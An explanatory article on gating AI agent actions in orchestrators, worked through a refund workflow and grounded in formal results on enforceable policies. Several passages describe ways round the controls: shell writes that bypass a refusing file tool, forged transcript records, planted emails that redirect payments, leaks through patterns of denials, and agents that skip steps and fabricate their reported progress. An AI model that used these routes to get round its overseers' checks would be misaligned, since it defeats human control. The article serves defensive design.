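# Supervising AI agent workflows from the orchestrator: gates on state changes, branches and external calls

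## How an agent workflow runs and where it can be stopped

An AI agent consists of a language model and a program, called the orchestrator, that carries out the model's requests. The model changes nothing in the world by itself. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a function from a sequence of tokens to a probability distribution over the next token, with no side effects and no lasting state. To look up an order or pay out money, the model writes a request in an agreed format, known as a tool call. The orchestrator runs the matching function and returns the result to the model as more text. It also keeps the state of the task and starts each step. Since a tool call is only text until the orchestrator acts on it, the orchestrator can check the call first and decline to act. A gate is a check that must return a verdict before a step takes effect.

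### Agent loops and workflow graphs

Orchestrators differ in whether code or the model picks the next step. In a December 2024 post on building agents, Anthropic called systems "workflows" if predefined code directs the model and its tools, and "agents" if the model directs its own process.

An agent in this sense runs as a loop. The orchestrator sends the model the task, the conversation so far and a list of tools. The model replies with a tool call or a final answer. If it replies with a tool call, the orchestrator runs the call, appends the result and sends the whole conversation back. LangChain, the company behind the LangGraph library, recommends this design for problems whose steps nobody can predict. The model's replies alone determine the order of the steps, so no line of the program puts, say, identifying the customer before looking up the order.

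In a workflow graph, the developer defines the steps as nodes and the permitted moves between them as edges. In LangGraph, as LangChain documents it, a node is an ordinary function that may call a model or run fixed code. A normal edge always leads to the same next node. A conditional edge calls a routing function, or router, which reads the current state and returns the name of the node to run next. The shared state is a set of named fields that all nodes read and update. By default, a new value overwrites the old one, but a field can have a reducer, a function that merges the two, for instance by appending to a list.

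The orchestrator can also save checkpoints, which are copies of the state from which an interrupted run can resume. LangGraph saves them between steps, not partway through a node, so a retried node starts again from its first line. If a node pays a refund and crashes before it finishes, the retry pays the refund again unless the request includes an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the payment service recognise a repeated request.

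Most systems mix the two designs. In its Agent Framework documentation, Microsoft places them at the ends of a spectrum and has the developer choose whether a model, ordinary code or a person should decide at each step. In *STAGE* (2026), the model works inside the nodes with the tools each node assigns to it, and the workflow can branch only on outcomes that the node has declared in advance. *GraphFlow* (Morris, Valles and Hosseini Ghomi, 2026) keeps the model further from execution, letting it write, select and launch workflows that a separate runtime executes.

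Morris and colleagues argue for fixing the steps because failures compound. If each of ten steps succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole run succeeds about 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power). A 90% success rate overall would need about 99% at each step. They concede that real failures are seldom independent, and retries help, so the figures illustrate the problem rather than measure it. A graph also requires somebody to know the procedure beforehand, which is usually the case for refunds.

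### One refund, step by step

Take an online shop with the following refund workflow:

1. Identify the customer.
2. Fetch the order.
3. Decide whether the order is eligible for a refund.
4. Branch: up to $100, go straight to payment; above $100, get approval.
5. Pay the refund.
6. Send a receipt.

One further rule covers all runs together: no customer may receive more than $250 a day.

Suppose a customer writes that a coffee grinder arrived broken and asks for a $140 refund. The first node verifies the customer's login and writes a customer number into the shared state. The second queries the order database and stores the order's price, date and owner. The third gives the order, the complaint and the returns policy to a model, which outputs "eligible". The router compares the $140 with the $100 threshold and selects the approval node, where the orchestrator saves a checkpoint and waits. After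 a clerk approves the refund, the payment node calls the payment service, and the last node emails the receipt.

Two kinds of decision steered this run. *Workflow as Knowledge* (Quinto, Rozzi and Zanitti, 2026) calls them "derive" (deterministic computation over the state, such as the comparison with $100) and "infer" (a model's judgement, such as the finding of eligibility). In the paper's proposal, the model fills declared slots and cannot add transitions, but a value it fills in may still determine which declared branch the executor takes. This matters for supervision because an incorrect value can bypass a check even when every transition is permitted. For example, if the workflow takes the amount from the model's summary of the complaint rather than from the order database, and the model writes $95 instead of $140, the refund skips the clerk.

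### Four places for a gate

Checks are most commonly placed directly before a tool call. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) describes a hook that the framework runs before each call. The call does not proceed until the hook returns a policy decision, so an attacker who persuades the model to request a payment still needs the policy to allow it. A check here can use the tool's name, its arguments and usually the session's history. It can also query other systems. The gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), for example, are small Python conditions over the arguments and the database. In the refund workflow, such a gate could compare the requested amount with the price on file, which would catch the 95 written instead of 140.

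A gate on tool calls can't detect actions that take effect by another route. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, count 15 routes by which an agent's decision can take effect, including a tool whose own code opens a file or a network connection, and a background process that keeps running after the call has returned. They replayed 15 fixed actions through a real agent program and compared the controls' records with those of a sensor in the operating system's kernel. With permission checks inside the agent program and a gateway in front of its tool servers, the controls checked every tool call, but eight other actions (direct network connections, new processes, file writes and access to credentials) ran without any policy check. The replay covered only four of the 15 routes, and the findings on the rest come from analysing the designs. A refund agent with six fixed tools and no command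 line lacks many of these routes, but it can still act through its tools' own code.

A gate can also check writes to the shared state. It can compare the old value with the new one and verify which node is writing, so that only the identification node can set the customer number and only the approval node can mark a refund as approved. By default, LangGraph lets any node write any field. *StateGate* (2026) allows only the orchestrator to write to the authoritative state, because an agent that certifies its own progress tends to skip steps and fabricate results. *AGATE* (2026) is less strict with protected memory files. Its gate refuses the final write but stores the agent's text as a draft.

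A state gate cannot establish whether a value is true. For example, "eligible" is a well-formed entry even if the model misjudged the complaint. The gate also does not cover changes to saved state that bypass the orchestrator's write path. Li and colleagues placed a forged record in the saved transcripts of three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. When resumed, all three loaded the record as a message from the user.

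On a transition or branch, the gate compares the proposed next step with the steps that the current state allows. This is the natural place for rules about order. *StateGate* puts a check at the entrance to each stage that reads the orchestrator's own snapshot, not the agent's account of its progress. But a gate here can't detect what happens inside a node. If the payment node makes two payments instead of one, the transitions into and out of it look the same. The gate also has to cover every mechanism that selects a next step. In LangGraph, a node can return a command that names its successor, and any fixed edge from that node still runs as well. If a developer adds such a command for the approval step but forgets to delete the old edge to the payment node, the graph asks the clerk for approval and makes the payment at the same time.

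The last position is at the external commit, when an effect leaves the system and can't be undone. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *Kairos*, run the whole agent in a small virtual machine and place the monitor outside it, where tool calls, shell commands and scripts written by the agent all arrive as the same file and network operations. The monitor records each operation's channel, direction, type, target and content. This closes most of the gaps that Toyoda and colleagues found at the tool-call layer, but the records show less about what each operation means. A payment request for $140 looks the same whether or not a clerk approved it, so the monitor can distinguish the two cases only if its records include the approval.

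A check further down, in the operating system's kernel, could in principle cover 13 of the 15 routes unconditionally, according to Toyoda and colleagues, but it works from file paths and network endpoints, without the name of the tool or the session. When they tested a real kernel-level product, it missed eight of the 15 actions, including all seven tool calls, because a kernel check covers only the operations for which the product has installed hooks. It therefore makes sense to place gates at several layers. According to the same analysis, though, combining positions above the kernel gives the policy more information about the calls it already checks but covers none of the five routes that all of those positions miss.

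### Verdicts, and what the agent receives after a denial

In its simplest form, a gate is a function, which *Agentao* (2026) writes as D : T × A × Σ × P → {allow, prompt, deny}. T is the set of tools, A the possible arguments, Σ the state of the run and P the active policy; "prompt" means asking somebody. Agentao assembles P in layers, with hard safety checks before the ordinary rules, so that a broad permission in a later layer cannot override a specific prohibition.

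Some frameworks add a fourth verdict, which is to modify the call. In *Orchestral AI* (2026), a hook can do this as well as approve or reject a call. A refund gate, for example, might replace the account number the model supplied with the card that paid for the order. The agent then needs to receive the altered arguments along with the result, or it will base its next steps on the refund it requested instead of the one that was made.

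When a call is held for approval, there may be nobody there to approve it. *AGATE* distinguishes an attended mode, in which the host program can request approval, from an unattended mode, in which the gate denies the call and keeps it for later review. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) has a "clarify" verdict but does not count it as stopping a violation when scoring its system, because the outcome still depends on the user.

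An agent can keep working while one of its steps is held. In Kairos, it continues with a private copy of its files, or with a stand-in reply from the outside service, until a second decision-maker (a language model by default, or a person) releases or refuses the step. A refund agent could draft a receipt while the payment is held, though the receipt would be held too. This only works when the agent can continue without the real answer. Hempel and colleagues compared the full system with a strict version that refused every step the policy could not approve, using AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with planted attacks. The full system completed 85.1% of the harmless tasks and the strict version 42.7%, with no measurable difference in how many attacks succeeded.

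After the orchestrator denies a call, it has to return a message to the model, and the wording affects whether the run recovers. In an example from *Soteria* (2026), the model tries to skip a required check. The gate blocks the call and returns an error listing the actions available in the current state, and the model corrects itself over the next two steps. If an approver refuses a call, *Soteria* sends the reason back to the model. It aborts the run if a call executes but its result violates the stated postcondition, and it silently drops any call made after the task has finished. *StateGate* returns the run to an earlier point with a list of what is missing, and stops the run after a set number of retries.

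A refusal that gives a reason can leak information. Toyoda and colleagues mention an attack, "causality laundering", that extracts information from the pattern of denials. If the gate returns "this order belongs to another customer", it confirms that the order exists. Even a helpful message doesn't guarantee that the model will do the right thing next. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) points out that when a gate refuses a booking and lets the run continue, it can prevent a wrong action but cannot force a right one, and the failures that remain are omissions. For example, if a customer is owed $140 and never receives it, none of the gates described so far is triggered.

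### Why an instruction in the prompt is not a gate

The easiest way to impose the refund rules is to write them into the model's prompt, and many products do little more than that. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) examined 14 policy layers in production systems and found that 5 rely on the model to comply with text it has been given. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) explain in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that such instructions make violations rarer by changing the probabilities of the agent's possible courses of action. If the model still breaks a rule, because it misread the rule or because a customer's message contained a persuasive counter-instruction, nothing stops the tool call from taking effect. They also object to checks that run inside the agent's own process, since an agent that can write code can in principle write code that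 avoids them.

Computer security has had a standard for this since 1972, when a study for the US Air Force led by James Anderson described the reference monitor. This mechanism enforces access rules and must be always invoked, tamper-proof and small enough to verify. Li and colleagues argue that rules in a prompt meet none of these criteria, and their tests of the three coding agents show how easily real checks fall short too. When the file-editing tool refused to write a file, the agent could write it through the shell, so the check was not always invoked. A permission monitor that was itself a language model received text the agent controlled, which makes the monitor hard to call tamper-proof.

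Complete mediation, a principle that Saltzer and Schroeder stated in 1975, requires every relevant action to pass through the check. Whether this holds depends on the whole installation, because mediation is complete only if the agent has no other way to act (*Proof-Carrying Contracts*, 2026). A gate in front of the refund tool is enough as long as the agent cannot get the payment service's password. If the password is in a file that another tool can read, the agent can bypass the gate. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) addresses this by having the target systems reject any change that does not carry the credentials of the broker, the component that does the checking.

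The verification requirement is hard to meet because some decisions need a judgement that no small program can make. Kairos therefore separates enforcement from judgement. A small, trusted component guarantees that no effect escapes without being released. An untrusted language model rules on doubtful cases, but only for effects that the written policy has deferred to it. Even a perfect reference monitor enforces whatever policy it receives. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) notes that the reference monitor concept does not determine which approvals or evidence a transaction should require.

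### What a rule needs to know

The policies differ in how much of the run a gate must have on record to enforce them. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into four classes, and the refund workflow adds limits on totals.

| Class of policy | What the verdict depends on | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Action-local | The pending call and its arguments | Refuse any single refund above $250 |
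| Relational | Data from earlier in the run | The order must belong to the customer identified in step 1 |
| Metric | Time elapsed since an earlier event | A clerk's approval lapses after 24 hours |
| Content-semantic | The meaning of a text | The complaint must describe a fault that the returns policy covers |
| Limit on totals | A sum over several calls or runs | At most $250 per customer per day |

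Ordinary access control belongs in the first row. It grants or withholds a tool regardless of what the agent did before. Kaptein and colleagues therefore define a policy more generally, as a function of the agent's identity, the path so far, the proposed action and the state of the organisation.

Kekatos and colleagues use two runs of a banking task to show what the path adds. In both, the agent reads the inbox, fetches past transactions and sends money. In the first, the money goes to a supplier whose account number came from the transaction lookup. In the second, it goes to an account number that appears only in the text of a planted email. The final call has the same form in both runs, so a check on that call alone cannot tell them apart. In the refund example, the equivalent would be a payout to the card on the order compared with a payout to a card number that the customer typed into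 the chat.

Time can change a verdict in the same way. Kekatos and colleagues wrote logs to test a 24-hour consent rule, and a data export passed when the consent was 12 hours old but counted as a violation at 48 hours. Such rules depend on what the trace records. Kekatos and colleagues propose that every trace include a timestamp, the source of the data, an approval identifier and the state before and after each event. The program running the agent has all of this information when it dispatches a call.

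Content-semantic rules can't be checked this way because they depend on what a sentence means, which a record of calls and times can't establish. These rules matter for refunds. Morris and colleagues cite a case in which a tribunal held an airline responsible for its chatbot's incorrect statements about refunds. A payment gate can't stop a false promise made in a chat window, because the promise never passes through the gate.

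The approval threshold has to apply to the total refunded on an order, not to each payment. Otherwise, an agent could pay the $140 for the coffee grinder as two refunds of $70, each below the threshold and together well within the daily cap. The daily cap has a different problem because it spans runs. Suppose the customer has already received $100 today and opens two chats, each asking for $90. Both gates read $100 from the ledger, calculate a new total of $190 and allow the payment, which brings the day's total to $280. To prevent this, the gate has to check and reserve the amount in one indivisible operation, then release the reservation if the payment fails.

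## What a gate can enforce: results from proofs

A gate has to decide on a pending step using only what has happened in the run so far. Computer scientists have proved which rules such a check can enforce. The proofs cover programs in general, so they apply to an orchestrator whichever model it calls, as long as the gate meets the proofs' assumptions.

### Safety and liveness

The proofs represent a run as a trace, meaning a finite or infinite sequence of actions. They represent most rules as tests that each trace passes or fails.

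A safety property is a rule that something bad never happens. More exactly, every trace that breaks the rule begins with a finite prefix after which every possible continuation breaks it too. "Identify the customer before fetching the order" is a safety property because once the agent has fetched an order for an unidentified customer, no later step can undo the violation.

A liveness property is a rule that something good eventually happens. Every finite trace can be continued in a way that satisfies the rule. "A receipt follows every refund" is a liveness property, because an agent that has paid ten refunds without sending a receipt could still send all ten receipts.

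Alpern and Schneider proved in the 1980s that any rule about single traces combines a safety property with a liveness property. In the rule "Get approval before the refund and send a receipt after it", the approval requirement is the safety property and the receipt requirement is the liveness property.

### Monitors that can only stop a run

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) analyses monitors that inspect each step just before it takes effect and terminate the program if the step would break a rule. Such a monitor has no information about later steps or the program's other possible runs. Schneider proved that it can enforce only safety properties.

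If the monitor stops a run at some prefix, it cuts off every continuation, so stopping is justified only if all of them break the rule. If the monitor lets the prefix through, the program might finish or crash at that point, so the prefix must comply as it stands. A violation must also show after finitely many steps, or the monitor will never have a reason to act. Any rule that meets these conditions is a safety property. With any other rule, a halting monitor either lets some violations through or stops some compliant runs.

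Schneider describes the monitor as a security automaton. It has a set of states, one or more start states, a set of inputs (the steps it observes) and a transition function that maps each state and input to the states that may follow. If no state may follow, the automaton rejects the step and the monitor stops the run. In one of his examples, the states are "no file read" and "file read". The state "file read" has no transition for sending a message, so the program can't send a message once it has read a file.

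The automaton for "identify before fetching the order" also needs two states:

| Current state | Identification succeeds | Agent requests an order | Any other step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unidentified (start) | Go to "identified" | No transition: deny | Stay |
| Identified | Stay | Stay | Stay |

In a compliant trace, the agent reads the returns policy, identifies the customer, fetches the order and pays the refund. The automaton stays in "unidentified" after the first step, moves to "identified" after the second and remains there. In a violating trace, the agent reads the returns policy and then requests the order without identifying the customer. The automaton is still in "unidentified", which has no transition for that request, so the gate denies it before the query reaches the database.

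The automaton's state has to change only when the identification succeeds, because otherwise a failed login would unlock the orders. The automaton above also lets an identified customer see anyone's order. To prevent this, it has to store the customer number and compare it with the order's owner. Schneider's definition permits this, since a state can consist of several variables. Complete mediation also requires "requests an order" to cover every way of reading one, including queries through a general database tool if the agent has one.

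Most orchestrators return an error after a denial and let the agent try something else, whereas Schneider's monitor ends the run. He found that also letting the monitor notify the program, as these orchestrators do, does not enlarge the set of rules it can enforce. He also showed that a gate can run several automata side by side and enforce all their rules by denying any step that one of them rejects, so the shop can write a small automaton for each rule. These results do not protect against excessive strictness, because a gate that denies every call satisfies every rule of this kind while blocking every refund.

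### A timed approval

Recent software for supervising agents uses the same construction. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework, developed at Barclays and Columbia University, that compiles rules about sequences of events into finite-state machines. Its example is a bank transfer that needs a manager's approval. The machine starts in an idle state and moves to "pending approval" when the agent calls the transfer tool. If an approval from someone in a manager's role arrives within 60 seconds, the machine moves to an accepting state. If none arrives, the machine can report a violation to the part of the framework that decides how to restrict the agent.

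This can stop the transfer only if the orchestrator holds the call while the machine is pending, so that no money moves if those 60 seconds run out. If the call goes ahead in the meantime, the orchestrator can only report the timeout after the payment has left.

The machines also depend on events arriving in order. MI9 buffers events to put them back in sequence, and processes any that arrive too late for the buffer as they come in. Wang and colleagues claim that this can cause missed violations but never false alarms. Their own example seems to contradict this, because the machine would flag a compliant transfer if a manager approved it in time but the approval event reached the machine after the timeout.

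In an evaluation on 1,033 synthetic scenarios, MI9 as a whole reportedly detected 99.81% of violations but blocked only 57.8% of the attempts at runtime. Language models wrote the scenarios and governance logs, and a language model graded the results, so these figures are weak evidence of how the machines would perform on real runs.

MI9 keeps a separate state machine for each agent. If an agent requests two transfers and a manager approves one, the agent's identity isn't enough to determine which transfer was approved. Rules that require approval for each request therefore need a variable that identifies the request.

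### A rule with a variable

First-order temporal logic can express such a rule in one line:

□ ∀x (destroy(x) → ◆ approve(x))

The formula means that at every point in the run, for every item x, if the agent destroys x, then somebody has approved x at that point or earlier. The symbol □ means "at every point in the run", ∀x means "for every x", the arrow means "if … then", and ◆ means "at some point up to now".

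Because the condition depends only on past events, the rule is a safety property, and a gate can check it with a table. The gate adds x to the table whenever somebody approves x, and looks x up whenever the agent asks to destroy it. If somebody approves only file A, and the agent then asks to delete A and later B, the gate allows the first deletion and denies the second. An automaton that recorded only whether any approval had occurred would allow both.

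For refunds, x would be an order and "destroy" would be a payment above $100. This rule is too loose, because one approval of an order permits any number of payments on it. To limit each approval to one payment, the shop would have to require that no refund on the order has taken place since the approval. It would also have to include the amount in the rule, or a clerk's approval of $140 would cover a payment of $1,400.

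The table may grow without limit. Schneider's automata can have infinitely many states. He notes that real monitors have finite memory, but expects practical policies to need only modest storage. If approvals expire after 24 hours, the gate can keep the table smaller by deleting older entries.

### Holding back and adding steps

Some gates can hold or change a step as well as refuse it. In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) worked out what these powers add. A truncation automaton can only stop the run, like Schneider's monitor. A suppression automaton can also drop single actions, an insertion automaton can add actions, and an edit automaton can do both. They require any of these monitors to be sound, meaning that everything reaching the outside world obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that a run which already complies keeps its meaning.

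If the monitor must let each permitted action through before it considers the next, and the program may attempt any sequence of actions, all four automata enforce exactly the safety properties, so the extra powers don't let a monitor enforce anything more. A monitor that alters a trace because it currently breaks the rule can't undo the alteration if the next action would have made the trace comply.

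A monitor can enforce more rules if it may hold actions back and release them later. Ligatti and colleagues proved that such a monitor, called an edit automaton, can enforce any rule on finite runs that a computer can check. It withholds every action until the collected sequence complies, then releases the whole sequence. In their example, a customer who takes apples from a market must pay for them, before or after taking them. The automaton releases both actions together or neither.

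Ligatti, Bauer and Walker's *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005) covers programs that may run forever. It proves that edit automata can enforce "renewal" properties, provided that a run with no actions complies and a computer can check whether any given finite trace complies. Under a renewal property, an infinite run complies exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes comply. Renewal properties include all safety properties and some liveness properties, such as "a run that does anything must eventually perform an audit". They exclude "the program eventually closes every resource it opens" when there are several resources, because a program can always open a new one before closing the last. Similarly, if a new refund always begins before the previous receipt goes out, a gate that waits until every refund has its receipt may wait forever.

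A gate could still enforce "a receipt follows every refund" for one refund at a time by holding the payment until the agent submits the receipt and then releasing both. But if the receipt has to quote the payment service's confirmation number, the agent can't write it until the payment has gone through. Ligatti and colleagues recognise this limit. A monitor can't wait for the reply to an email before deciding whether to send the email. The stand-in replies in Kairos have the same limit.

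The gate could instead let the payment through, send the receipt itself and drop the duplicate if the agent sends one later. To do this, the gate needs the customer's address and access to the email service. Ligatti and colleagues note that monitors sometimes lack the secret keys needed to perform an action on the program's behalf.

A workflow graph offers a third solution. The limit on halting monitors assumes that the program may produce any sequence of actions, and a graph rules out many sequences. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of programs that close every open resource at each exit. A monitor can safely let such a program open a resource, because the program's code guarantees that it will be closed. If every path from the payment node leads to the receipt node, the gate can likewise allow the payment and rely on the graph for the receipt. This guarantee comes from analysing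 the graph before the run, and it fails if the run crashes between the two nodes and nobody resumes it.

### Receipts and deadlines

If the receipt rule has no deadline, no gate can establish during a run that an agent has broken it. Suppose the agent pays a refund at 10:00 and there is still no receipt at 10:05 or the next morning. At both points, the agent's next action could still be the receipt, which would satisfy the rule, so the monitor can only report that the receipt is still missing.

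If the rule requires a receipt within ten minutes, a trace that reaches 10:11 without one has permanently violated it. The deadline makes the rule a safety property, so a program that reads the log can identify every violation. Preventing violations is harder. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes actions that a monitor can control from those it can only observe, such as clock ticks, and compares two rules with the same time limit. The first forbids logins for three time units after a failure, and a monitor can enforce it by stopping any login that comes too early. The second requires a delivery within three time units of every request. A monitor that can only halt the system can't enforce this rule, because a clock tick triggers the violation and stopping the program doesn't stop the clock.

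Schneider had already noted this exception to his result and suggested avoiding it by counting the limit in program steps, which a monitor can stop. What a gate can do about the receipt rule therefore depends on how the rule is worded.

| Wording of the rule | When a violation becomes certain | What the gate can do |
|---|---|---|
| A receipt follows every refund | Never during the run | Report that a receipt is missing |
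| A receipt follows within ten minutes | When the ten minutes are over | Send the receipt itself before time runs out |
| After a refund, the next external call must be its receipt | When the agent requests another call | Deny the other call |
| No refund for ten minutes after a failed login | When the agent requests a refund too early | Deny the refund |

A gate can enforce the ten-minute rule only if it has its own timer and can add actions. It might wait nine minutes for the agent and then send a standard receipt, though the email service must still accept the message in time. To enforce the "next external call" rule, the gate only needs to be able to deny actions, but this rule guarantees less. Schneider describes a similar rule for a seller who, after taking a payment, may do nothing except provide the service. The seller can comply by doing nothing at all. Likewise, an agent that stops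 after the refund doesn't break the rule, even though the customer gets no receipt.

### The daily limit when refunds run in parallel

"At most $250 per customer per day" is also a safety property, because once a payment takes the day's total past $250, no later step can undo the violation. But the limit applies to the merged trace of every run that pays this customer, and the proofs assume a monitor that handles one step at a time. Parallel runs break that assumption, as in the earlier example of two simultaneous chats. If the customer has already received $180 today and runs A and B each request $60 at once, both gates calculate a total of $240 and allow the payment, and the customer ends up with $300.

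Each gate applied the rule correctly to the figures it had. Keeping one automaton per agent, as MI9 does, can't prevent this, because neither automaton records the other agent's payment. The market example in *Edit Automata* doesn't cover the case either, because it models only one customer and leaves out isolation, the requirement that concurrent transactions don't expose unfinished results to one another.

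Atomic reservation closes the gap. For each customer and day, the ledger records the amount paid and the amount reserved for payments in progress. Before a payment, the gate checks whether paid + reserved + the new amount is at most $250 and, if so, reserves the new amount. The database performs the check and the update as a single operation, so no other run can read or change the sums in between. If A comes first, its check gives 180 + 0 + 60 = 240, and the gate reserves $60. B's check then gives 180 + 60 + 60 = 300, and the gate denies B's refund. If A's payment succeeds, the ledger moves the $60 from "reserved" to "paid"; if it fails, the ledger removes the reservation.

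A simple proof shows that this works. At the start of the day, paid + reserved is zero. A reservation increases this total only if the result stays within $250, a successful payment moves money from reserved to paid without changing the total, and a failed payment reduces it. The total therefore can't exceed $250, whatever order these events occur in, and neither can the amount paid.

The proof requires every refund, including those that staff enter by hand, to go through the reservation, and it requires the ledger to keep a reservation for as long as the payment might still succeed. If the payment service stops responding, the gate can't determine whether the money left, and releasing the reservation after a minute could let the customer exceed the limit. The gate should keep the reservation and use the payment's idempotency key to check with the service whether the payment succeeded. B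 may then be denied a refund because of a payment that fails a second later, so it can be better to make B wait for a while than to deny it immediately.

### Rules that compare runs

The daily limit concerns many runs, but a single merged trace still contains everything needed to check it. Some confidentiality rules don't have this feature. Suppose the shop keeps a fraud score for each customer and wants the agent's messages to reveal nothing about it. In its strict form, this requirement is known as non-interference: if two runs differ only in the score, the customer must receive the same messages in both. (As language models choose words partly at random, the requirement for an agent would be that each message is equally likely in both cases.)

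Rules that relate several runs to one another are called hyperproperties. One example is a rule that the score must not affect the agent's answer. If the agent writes "We can't refund this order", whether the score affected that answer can't be determined from the trace of that run, because it depends on what the agent would have written with a different score. Schneider makes this point about information flow in general and concludes that no monitor of single executions can enforce such a policy exactly.

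A monitor can ensure that output doesn't depend on particular data by enforcing a stricter rule that implies this. For example, Schneider's automaton blocks messages after a file read. Similarly, if a gate blocks every message and payment to the customer once the agent has read the fraud score, whatever the customer received came before the agent knew the score and can't depend on it. But the gate also blocks a receipt that would have been identical under any score. A gate that records provenance can block only the messages that the score may have influenced. It will still block some harmless messages, because it has to treat possible influence as actual influence.

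For a refund desk, strict non-interference would probably be the wrong requirement. A fraud score is meant to affect who gets a refund, so customers can infer something about the score from the decision. The shop would have to specify what the agent may disclose, for example the decision but not the reason.

### Separation of duty and workflows that nobody can finish

Approval rules often specify who may act as well as what must happen first. Separation of duty divides a task among several people so that nobody can commit fraud alone. Bertino, Ferrari and Atluri use a tax refund as their example in *The Specification and Enforcement of Authorization Constraints in Workflow Management Systems* (1999). A clerk prepares the cheque, and two managers each decide whether to approve it. A third manager collects their decisions, and a second clerk issues or voids the cheque.

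Each of these requirements is a safety property. If a manager tries to approve the same cheque twice, the gate can deny the second attempt. But in an office with only two managers, both have to give a decision, so nobody is left to collect the results. The gate will correctly deny either manager who tries to collect them, and the taxpayer never receives the refund.

The workflow satisfiability problem asks whether there is any way to assign people to steps that satisfies all the rules. Suppose the shop splits its larger refunds into three steps and requires a different person for each:

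| Step | Who may do it |
|---|---|
| Confirm eligibility | Ana, Ben |
| Approve the refund | Ben, Carla |
| Release the payment | Carla |

Only one assignment works. Carla has to release the payment, so Ben has to approve and Ana has to confirm eligibility. If Ana is ill, the refund can't be completed. Even when everyone is at work, a gate that checks one step at a time can allow a step that makes the refund impossible to complete. For example, the gate lets Ben confirm eligibility because he is authorised to do so. Carla then has to approve, which leaves nobody who may release the payment.

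To avoid this, the gate has to check before each step whether the remaining steps would still have a valid assignment, and refuse Ben the first step even though he is authorised to do it. A gate can enforce this stricter safety property only if it has information about which steps are still to come. It can get that information from a workflow graph, but not from an agent that chooses its own steps.

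Bertino and colleagues classify rules by when a system can check them. It can check a static rule, such as a minimum number of roles, before the workflow starts. A dynamic rule depends on the history of the run, such as a ban on retrying a task after failing it more than four times. Most of their rules are hybrid, meaning the system can check them partly in advance. For example, if two different managers must approve a cheque and there is only one manager, the system can tell before the run that the rule can't be met. If there are several, it still has to check who approves. Their planner computes possible assignments before the run and revises them if something goes wrong, such as a task failing. It assumes that tasks run one after another and relies on an estimate of how often each will occur, so it suits a fixed refund procedure better than an open-ended agent.

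Checking every assignment soon becomes impractical. Three people and three steps give 27 combinations, but 200 people and ten steps give about 10²³. *Satisfiability and Resiliency in Workflow Authorization Systems* (Wang and Li, 2010) shows that the problem is NP-complete even with simple rules such as "different people must do these two steps", which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. If the rules only require the same person or different people for certain steps, there are methods whose running time rises steeply with the number of steps but only moderately with the number of staff. Most approval workflows have few steps, so these methods should suit the shop. This limit on running time no longer holds if the shop can define arbitrary relations between people, such as conflicts of interest.

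These methods tell users apart by identity. If the shop lets a second AI agent approve refunds, the two agents count as different users, even if they run the same model and would make the same mistake. The shop would have to decide whether to treat them as one user, and doing so would leave fewer possible approvers.

Wang and Li also studied resiliency, which is whether a workflow can still finish when some of the staff are absent. The shop's workflow isn't resilient, because it can't finish if Ana, Ben or Carla is absent. With a fourth employee authorised for all three steps, it could finish despite any single absence, provided the gate also looks ahead when it assigns the first steps.

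## Checking the workflow graph and its branches before a run

A gate allows or blocks one step of one run. A workflow graph lists every move the orchestrator may make, so a program can check all the paths through it before a run starts. This static analysis can find a missing approval on a branch that no test has exercised. It can also show that a receipt step follows every payment, which a gate cannot do because it can check only the steps taken so far.

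### Every path to the payment

In a graph with one entry, node A dominates node B if every path from the entry to B passes through A. An approval step covers a payment if it dominates the payment step.

To test whether every path to a payment passes through an approval step, a program deletes that step and its edges, then follows the remaining edges from the entry. If the search still reaches the payment, some path skips the approval. Otherwise the approval dominates the payment. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that runs a version of this test on graphs it extracts from LangGraph and three other agent frameworks. It deletes every step that waits for a person and reports any sensitive tool that the search can still reach. The running time grows roughly in proportion to the size of the graph. On an artificial graph of 5,000 nodes, the tool's structural checks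 took about a tenth of a second.

The refund workflow has these edges:

- identify → fetch order → decide eligibility
- decide eligibility → compare amount, or → refuse
- compare amount → pay (up to $100), or → ask clerk (above $100)
- ask clerk → clerk approves, or → refuse
- clerk approves → pay → send receipt

Identification dominates the payment, because deleting it cuts the entry off from every other step. The clerk's approval does not dominate the payment, because small refunds go straight from the comparison to the payment. The shop wants small refunds to skip approval, so it has to separate them from large ones for the test to be useful. If it splits the payment into "pay small" and "pay large", then "clerk approves" dominates "pay large".

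Suppose messages to the clerk sometimes time out, and a developer adds a retry edge. The edge should lead from "ask clerk" back to "ask clerk", but the developer points it at "pay large", the step the run was heading for. Before the change, a search with "clerk approves" deleted reached every step except "pay large". After the change, the search also reaches "pay large", through identify → fetch order → decide eligibility → compare amount → ask clerk → pay large. The test fails, and the developer can see from the path which edge to fix.

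A retry edge from "pay large" to itself would pass the dominance test, because no run can reach that step for the first time without an approval. But the run might then pay twice on one approval. Dominance establishes only that an approval came earlier, so limiting each approval to one payment still requires a run-time check. The approval node must also represent only approvals that the clerk has granted. If it handles refusals as well, a faulty edge from a refusal to the payment still runs through that node, and the test won't detect the error.

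The program also has to recognise which steps are approvals. By default, Xavier and colleagues' tool looks for "human" in the names of LangGraph nodes. It would classify a node called "clerk approves" as a model call and raise a false alarm. A node called "human_readable_summary" would presumably count as an approval, which is worse because a graph with no approval could pass.

The same method can check the receipt rule by searching forwards from the payment. A program deletes "send receipt" and looks for a path from the payment to the end of the workflow. If there is none, no run can finish after a payment without sending a receipt. A run could still get stuck in a loop, so Xavier and colleagues also search backwards from the exits and flag any reachable step that has no path to an exit.

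### Different approvals on different branches

Suppose the shop wants a clerk to approve refunds between $100 and $200 and a manager to approve anything above that. Neither approval dominates the payment, because each lies on only one branch. Together they form a cut, since only small refunds can reach the payment if both are deleted.

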